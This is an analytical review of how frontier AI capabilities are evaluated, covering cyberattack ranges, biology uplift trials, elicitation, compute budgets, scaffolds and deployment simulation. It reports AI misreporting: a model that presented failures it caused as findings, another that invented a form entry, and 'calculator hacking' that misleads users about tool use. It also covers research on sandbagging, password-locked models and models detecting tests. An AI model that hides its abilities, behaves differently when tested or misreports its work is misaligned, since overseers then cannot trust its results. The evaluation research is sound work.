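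The weaknesses that limited AI systems at the start of the year did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, which is a large change. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as TechInformed summarises it, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors.

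Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that particular network. They are weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same simulation. The way the models succeeded is more informative. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and combining what they learned across different systems. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. The network had no planted route to find, so the models had to combine their skills in a way nobody had designed for them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can handle only familiar combinations.

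The result still doesn't extend to every real company. Zorz notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was there to respond, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. Other conditions may have held the models back, since AISI expects that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

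### Did single tasks predict the order of the models?

When models differ widely in ability, single tasks and simulations rank them in the same order. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of exploit development, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2, another model whose parameters anyone can download, scored 24%. In the simulation The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The strongest American models did much better than both on each test.

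Single tasks are less useful for separating models of similar strength. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks on every attempt, under a tight limit on computation. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. An evaluator would have called the two models tied on these tasks. The newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5, but six successes against three is weak evidence of a real difference. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 runs, their results would differ by at least that much 37% of the time. The first version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones just as often as GPT-5.5.

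AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows a clearer mismatch. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 single tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on these tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on The Last Ones range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single tasks but did worse than the still older Sonnet 4.5 on the range. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4-Pro on both tests, but the single tasks made both models look closer to the leading models than they were in a long attack.

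AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges but treats them as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks. It also can't tell why the models stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, when it may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going.

In *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence, follow a branching plan or repair their own errors. Irregular argues that tests of separate tasks therefore underestimate operational risk. But a test that misses these failures would make a model look more dangerous than it is, so on this evidence such tests should overestimate the risk.

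Kimi K3's results show how a test of a single skill could lead an evaluator to underestimate a model. The exploit benchmark covers 41 known flaws in a browser component, and the most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models achieved this for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a whole attack on a network, once in ten attempts, presumably because that network could be taken without the missing skill. An evaluator who had concluded from the benchmark that Kimi K3 could not carry out a whole attack would have been wrong, at least for weakly defended networks.

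### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can attack a simulated network by itself, but it needs a person to do laboratory work. The question in biology is therefore often how much more people can do with a model than without one, which is called uplift. Test scores had given reason for concern. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a co-author of the largest laboratory trial for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

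Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with access to the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 to a group with access to the internet only. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

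The main measure was success at the three core tasks. Four people with models achieved it (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five separate tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, slightly short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.

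The models also seem to have helped people make partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. From all five tasks together, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Progress on early steps can easily fail to show up in the final result. Suppose models raise the share of people who complete the early part of a project from 50% to 80% but don't help with the last step, which only one person in ten can do. Completion then rises from 5% to 8%. In a trial with 150 participants split into two equal groups, about four people would finish in one group and six in the other, and the trial couldn't distinguish that difference from luck.

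Few people succeeded in either group, so the trial could also have missed larger effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Before the trial, respondents expected completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Their forecast for the group with models implied about 21 successes, but there were only four. The predicted ratio between the groups, a little over two to one, is within the trial's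 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters therefore clearly underestimated how hard the work would be, but it is less certain whether they also overestimated the models' contribution.

The trial also didn't test how well people combine these skills. Some tasks became available only after others, but participants did them as separate exercises, not as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A real project would need all of that, so someone who succeeded in the trial might still have been unable to carry one out.

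### A trial of cyberattack skills

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a similar trial on computer attacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 participants of varying skill and gave a random half of them access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three complete attack chains on practice systems.

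AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed whole chains. Hardly anyone in either group finished the two harder chains. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. AI helped most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the models gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but didn't improve their performance equally at every later step.

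The pattern resembles the laboratory results, but it didn't last. RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. People in the original trial were given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful expertise, and the researchers intervened only when programs stopped responding.

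The retest changed the model and also let it act directly, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The retest also didn't test novices, although Sperisen and colleagues think anyone who can install the program could now solve the challenges. Even so, a developer who used the original trial to argue that unskilled people could not complete the harder chains would have been relying on a result that was already out of date when RAND published it in May 2026.

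Other evidence conflicts on who gains most. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams with AI were considerably more productive, while less skilled teams did worse with it. Hack The Box, the company that ran the competition, also analysed the results. This is weaker evidence than the RAND trial because teams were not randomly assigned, and those that used AI may have differed from the others in many ways. The competition also measured performance across a mix of 36 separate challenges, which may favour people who can spot and correct a model's mistakes.

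### Large gains on biology tasks at a computer

Uplift can also be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

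People with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers had expert scores. But the evidence comes from few people. Ten participants did all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 others did the programming tasks, usually one each.

The one set without a gain was a long virology design exercise. People scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given all participants a scientific paper containing the key method, which made the exercise easier for people without models, and the models didn't receive the paper. These conditions, rather than the exercise's length, may explain the lack of a gain. Length alone evidently doesn't prevent uplift, since the average score on one of two long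 programming tasks in another set rose from 17% to 78% with models.

### Explanations for the gap

The laboratory and cyberattack trials both found less uplift on whole tasks than people had expected from test scores. Unsystematic competence could produce this gap, because a long project is likely to include at least one of the combinations that the model handles badly. But several other explanations also fit the result.

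RAND's retest shows that the age and form of the models account for much of the cyberattack result. They explain less of the difference between the two biology studies. Zhang and colleagues' participants used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues' had access to the same models or close relatives. So models of the same generation helped greatly with problems on a computer but at most modestly in a laboratory.

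Hands-on skill is the obvious explanation for the difference, but it fits the details only partly. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if watching someone perform a technique teaches more than reading about it. Yet models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on manual technique. Part of another task was desk work, choosing the right genetic sequences and supplies, and Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently proposed wrong ones. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the correct materials.

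Those errors are the best candidate for unsystematic competence in either trial, because the same generation of models had done well on many biology benchmarks. But they could equally reflect ordinary weakness in biology. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone scored only 49% on a test of molecular biology. A model that gets about half of such questions wrong would probably make mistakes when planning a real experiment, even if its knowledge were systematic.

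Participants may also have used the models poorly. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, about half of what the models scored alone. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although pictures could have helped with troubleshooting. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more use would not have been enough without better use. As METR notes, such a trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. Its result will be too low if real users are more skilled or have longer to learn.

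In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of them needed at least three more attempts. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, so filters can't explain their result. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

To isolate a failure to combine skills, evaluators could start a model at each step of The Last Ones, a 32-step operation, with all the earlier steps correctly completed, and compare its success from those positions with its success in full runs. If the model could complete every step this way but still stalled in full runs, the cause would be trouble with combining skills, recovering from errors or following long plans, rather than missing knowledge. In a laboratory version, people who had passed the separate tasks would try to complete them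 as a single project. Few of Hong and colleagues' 153 participants would qualify, because only nine, four with models and five without, passed even the three core tasks.

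## Elicitation: what a failed test says about absence

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has a skill than failing is that it lacks one. A model that writes a working program has shown that it can, at least with the prompt and tools the tester gave it. A model that fails may lack the skill, but the tester may also have worded the request badly, left out a tool the model needed, or stopped the run too early. GPT-5.5 could not reliably complete one of AISI's longest hacking tasks until AISI removed a limit on computation. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance by removing such obstacles, through prompts, tools, more computation or further training.

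Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the skill itself. In a test of French vocabulary, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Testers only observe what a model exhibits under the prompts they try, so to prove that it lacks a capability, they would have to rule out every other reasonable prompt.

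### What unsystematic competence adds

Finding a good prompt takes far fewer tries if the model's skill is systematic. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the model needs exactly the right wording, which testers find once in 50 tries. If the same wording works for every item, they will find it after about 50 tries on average and can use it for the whole benchmark. If each item needs its own wording, they will need about 25,000 tries. In that case, a team that tried only ten wordings per item would miss about 82% of the items (0.98^10) and record the model as unable to do them.

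Unsystematic competence also limits what a success shows, because a prompt that works on one item may not work on the next. The claim that a model "has the capability" to find flaws in software is therefore too vague to test. A testable claim includes a range of cases, the conditions and a success rate, for example that the model finds the flaw in at least 30% of the programs in a named collection when given a debugger and ten attempts per program.

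A claim that a model lacks an ability needs the same detail. Testers can check whether the success rate on that collection is below 1% under those conditions, but not whether some other program, prompt or budget would produce a success.

### Trying again

The simplest kind of elicitation is to repeat the attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

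1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving an item on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Researchers use "pass@k" for the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The formula applies to a single item and can mislead badly when applied to a benchmark's average. Each of the three hypothetical models in the table scores 1% with one attempt per item.

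| Chance of success per attempt | Solved in 1 attempt | In 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every item | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% on one item in ten, zero on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% on one item in a hundred, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the general result that replacing unequal difficulties with their average overstates what repeated attempts will achieve. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), no budget can raise the share of items solved above one minus the share that the model never solves.

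Results on real tasks can be very uneven. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Claude Opus model completed six tasks every time, eight tasks never and the other 11 some of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, completing six of the 25 every time would imply a success rate of about 84% per attempt. At that rate, it would almost never fail a task eight times in a row, yet it did so on eight tasks. It may still be able to do some of those eight, since eight failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 31% by the bound for clean records.

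Testing more items doesn't solve this problem, because with one attempt per item, the three models in the table would produce the same pattern of results on any number of items. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this result. Evaluators who pool the results of n attempts per item can estimate the share of items solved within n attempts. Except in special cases, they can't determine the share that more attempts would solve without further assumptions about how difficulty varies.

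Singh and Singh illustrate this with public data in which Llama 3 models attempted each problem 10,000 times. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 126 of 127 school mathematics problems from GSM8K more than 20% of the time, but it solved the remaining one only 13 times. At that rate, a tester who made 16 attempts would have a 98% chance of seeing only failures, but 1,000 attempts would give a 73% chance of at least one success. The same model never solved 87 of 140 competition programming problems. Its success rate on any one of those could still be about 0.03%, but for most purposes a skill that rare is effectively absent under that prompt.

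### Bad luck, wording and missing ideas

Repeating a prompt tests only that prompt. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) tested how much different prompts could help. They collected 1,000 hard mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had failed in all 128 attempts. They then gave it another 128 attempts at each problem under several conditions.

| Prompt | Problems solved in 128 new attempts |
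|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.0% |
| With general advice, such as splitting the problem into parts | 22.6% |
| With hints written for a different problem | 23.9% |
| With hints written for that problem | 39.2% |

For nearly a fifth of the problems, the original failure was partly bad luck. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts about half the time. General changes to the prompt added only a few points, while hints specific to each problem added 20, so no single better wording would have revealed most of what the model could do.

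It is less clear whether the hints revealed a skill or supplied one. The researchers had trained a smaller model to produce them. Checks found the answer in the hints for only 3% of problems, but a hint can give away the key idea without giving the answer. However, the smaller model did worse when the researchers trained it to solve the problems directly, so the larger model must have contributed a good deal. The larger model also marked the answers, and with 128 attempts per problem, even rare marking errors could have raised all four figures.

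About 61% of the problems remained unsolved even with specific hints. This is better evidence of a missing skill than the original 128 failures, because the testers had varied the approach as well as repeating it.

### What fine-tuning recovered in hidden-skill experiments

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can reveal skills that prompting does not. To measure how well this works, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

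On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model mathematics, so the skill must already have been there. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples. Examples from one part of a subject usually restored performance in the other parts too. Poor examples left some of the skill hidden no matter how many the researchers used, which is a problem when a model's abilities exceed those of the people writing the examples.

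Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers, was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding skill but did worse on competition mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a later study by AISI and others, examined models that other researchers had trained to underperform on particular tests. Prompting didn't reliably reveal the hidden skills. Training on one correct example from an affected test restored full performance, but training on examples from tests where the models weren't underperforming did not. Some ordinary models also improved after the same training, so a test without fine-tuning can underestimate even a model that wasn't trained to underperform.

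These results are encouraging for evaluators, but they may not carry over to unsystematic competence. A password lock works like a single switch, and one example can be enough to flip it. As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, skills that are hidden for natural reasons may depend on context in much more complicated ways. In one model in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, for example, repaired skills mostly failed in new combinations. If a dangerous skill is patchy in this way, fine-tuning on a few examples will reveal it only on tasks similar to those examples.

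Repeated attempts can't replace fine-tuning either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes the current model and neither predicts nor bounds what it could do after more training. This matters most for models with public parameters, because anyone with enough computing power can train them further.

### How much computation the test allows

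A model that writes out its reasoning and uses tools can use up its budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, before it finishes a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this affects scores. They ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task, and added AISI's data on two kinds of hacking test, for a total of 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens. Models could submit new answers after a failure, and in half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, they were told whether each answer was correct.

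The benefit of a larger token budget depended on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, rose only 0.3 points. The gains on the first two varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems, so its average gain amounts to one or two problems.

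A failure is more informative if performance had stopped improving with more effort, but only about the kind of effort the testers increased. Longer runs hardly helped on HealthBench, but when models could submit further answers, the share of runs that reached a set score rose by 14.2 percentage points. On the shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so a failure at that limit is weak evidence of what a larger budget would achieve.

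Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Even the lower figure is generous, because it counts a run as successful if any submission was correct, and a real user would have to know which one. Scores with feedback are most realistic for tasks with a built-in check, such as making a program pass its tests.

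The best way to use a fixed budget also varies. Ten short runs solved 60.6% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions at least once, compared with 41.7% for one long run. On FrontierMath the average difference was under three points, and three of the newer models did better with one long run. An evaluator who used one method for every test would underestimate some models on some tests.

Tight budgets can also hide progress. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs solved it, which excludes most lucky successes. On every benchmark they analysed this way, newer models could reach more tasks, and they usually pulled ahead at large budgets. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small to show what this year's can do.

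### Scaffolds and answer formats

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it instructions, runs its tools and decides what happens next. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require skills such as web browsing and reading files. One let the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a complete plan before it began. Five models each attempted every question three times with each scaffold.

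On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the first scaffold and 84% with the second. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault at the model's provider. If those runs are counted as failures, the gap between its best and worst scaffolds falls from 28 points to 14. The first scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so Starace can't say how much of the gap comes from how the work was organised. The cause hardly matters to someone trying to show that a skill is absent, because the same model could look weak or strong depending on the setup.

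Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of all. No scaffold suited every model. Planning first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its best result on the harder questions (86.0%) and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 its worst on the easier ones (22.6%). All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so the gaps may differ in size when the models are used normally.

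A good score on a test of safe behaviour is reassuring, but it might not hold in a different setup. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, with no scaffold and with three different ones. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than two points. The third split each question into parts, gave each part to a separate call to the model, and combined the results. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

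Much of that drop may come from the test rather than the models. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. Gringras therefore compared 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On a test of whether models resist agreeing with the user's opinions, the average score was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. On a test of social bias, it was 94.3% with options and 99.2% without. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps include differences in marking as well as any differences in behaviour.

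Averages also hid large changes in individual models. On the test of agreeing with users, the splitting scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration separately. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the estimate is far too uncertain to support a decision about release.

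### A few long trials

Evaluators can't try every prompt, scaffold and budget on hundreds of items. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues for adding a few long trials in real settings, which researchers watch closely. If the model gets stuck on an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a check that the user is human, a person can step in, whereas an automated benchmark would count this as a failure. The researchers then read the records of what the model did instead of relying on a single score.

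In the first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of the model's own limitations, when it lost track of where its login details were. The model also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which was visible in the trial's records but would not have appeared in a pass/fail result.

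The trial's one success was good evidence that a model could complete the whole process, including the paperwork that coding benchmarks leave out, but weak evidence about how often a model would succeed. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, and one failure would have been compatible with a rate as high as 95%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank models. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, researchers would need about 40 runs of each. At the trial's cost of about $1,000 per run, that would come to $80,000, although nearly all of the $1,000 was spent on checking whether Apple had replied, which would be easy to do for less.

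Long trials can also make a failure more informative. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The unpublished papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. A test of the engineering alone would have missed this weakness. The agents had so much time and computation that a tight budget is unlikely to explain the failure. A better scaffold might still have helped, though, and two questions are too few to show how the agents would do on others.

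## What observation of deployed systems shows

Every test reflects its designers' guesses about what people will ask a model to do. Records of real use don't have this limitation, but developers normally get them only after release, when any harm has already happened. OpenAI has partly got around this problem by putting a new model into conversations that people had with an older one. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) presents the method as a supplement to targeted tests rather than a replacement for them.

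### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the full study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations, keep everything up to and including each message, and delete the rest. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then set a fixed grading prompt for each kind, and a grader model uses it to mark the replies. The forecast is the share of replies marked as misbehaviour. After release, the same graders mark real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access to the records can check the forecast.

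The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and actions such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

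They compared the method with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and the selected prompts in 7 (54%), which is about chance level. Both methods used real requests, so random sampling probably accounts for much of the difference. A prompt that caused trouble for one model may cause none for the next, and a collection of such prompts doesn't represent what users ask.

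Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. But a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common if rates vary widely between categories, and in a related analysis OpenAI describes failure categories whose rates span four orders of magnitude. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. At a factor of five, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies means the real rate could be anywhere from 2 to 50.

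Another way to forecast is to assume that every rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It won in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The 8 wins make the simulation look better than it is, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in categories picked for changing that much, and no one knows before release which categories those will be.

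### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. OpenAI already knew about the behaviour, which had first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before that release. The method could therefore detect a new kind of misbehaviour but still badly underestimate how often a later model would show it.

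A forecast like this can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. The researchers separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. If the simulated rate is still wrong on those conversations, changed conversations can't be the reason. The difference between its simulated rates on old and new conversations measures the effect of the change in what users ask.

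The two errors multiply. If the setting makes a behaviour appear at a tenth of its real rate, and the older conversations halve that figure, the forecast will be 20 times too low. The errors can also partly cancel if they run in opposite directions. In the study, the largest errors came mainly from the setting. If the setting had introduced no error, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

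Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was in their software, which generated replies through a different process than the product uses, and they have since fixed it. Tools are a harder problem because what a model finds when it searches the web or opens a file depends on the state of the world at that moment, which the conversation doesn't record. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm that the forecast is about.

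The researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real session alongside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the tool simulator had none of these aids. Simulated sessions that fool a judge may still give inaccurate rates of misbehaviour, but the early forecasts for these coding sessions look reasonable.

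Changes in what users ask can in theory ruin a forecast, so it is encouraging for extrapolation that here they caused an error of at most a factor of 2.5. However, the four releases were similar models in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a model can do something quite new.

### Signs of a test

Models also have little reason to suspect that a real conversation is a test. The researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its behaviour came from a test or from ordinary use. The copies classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%, apparently because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

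A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. These appeared in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want), 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The simulations used GPT-5.2's own past conversations. A new model might notice more often that a conversation is simulated, because the earlier replies attributed to it would come from an older model.

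### What the sample leaves out

Deployment simulation forecasts misbehaviour from a sample of real use, so it doesn't depend on the model's skills being systematic. But its forecasts apply only to the kinds of use in the sample. OpenAI left out business customers, programmers who connect to its models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data.

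Simulations are also likely to miss rare events. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing an example, while a product that handles 100 million would have about ten on average. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for this. That wouldn't help with requests that no one has made yet. People don't ask a model for things they know it can't do, so the records of a weak model contain few of the requests that a strong one will get.

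Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's records, so the study tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and forecasts of which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time. OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to decide whether a serious problem is rare enough to accept.

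### Equal on an index, unequal at work

An employer can't judge from misbehaviour rates whether a model can do a job. The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models against the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

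In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Despite having many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

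By November both companies had newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

This last result partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, the models will fail everything left in it until they improve.

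The 17-point gap is also uncertain. The October version had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a model could lose 18 points by getting zero instead of full marks on two of them. The other model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on another work-based test, which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who report this result in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, nevertheless judged it bad at software engineering.

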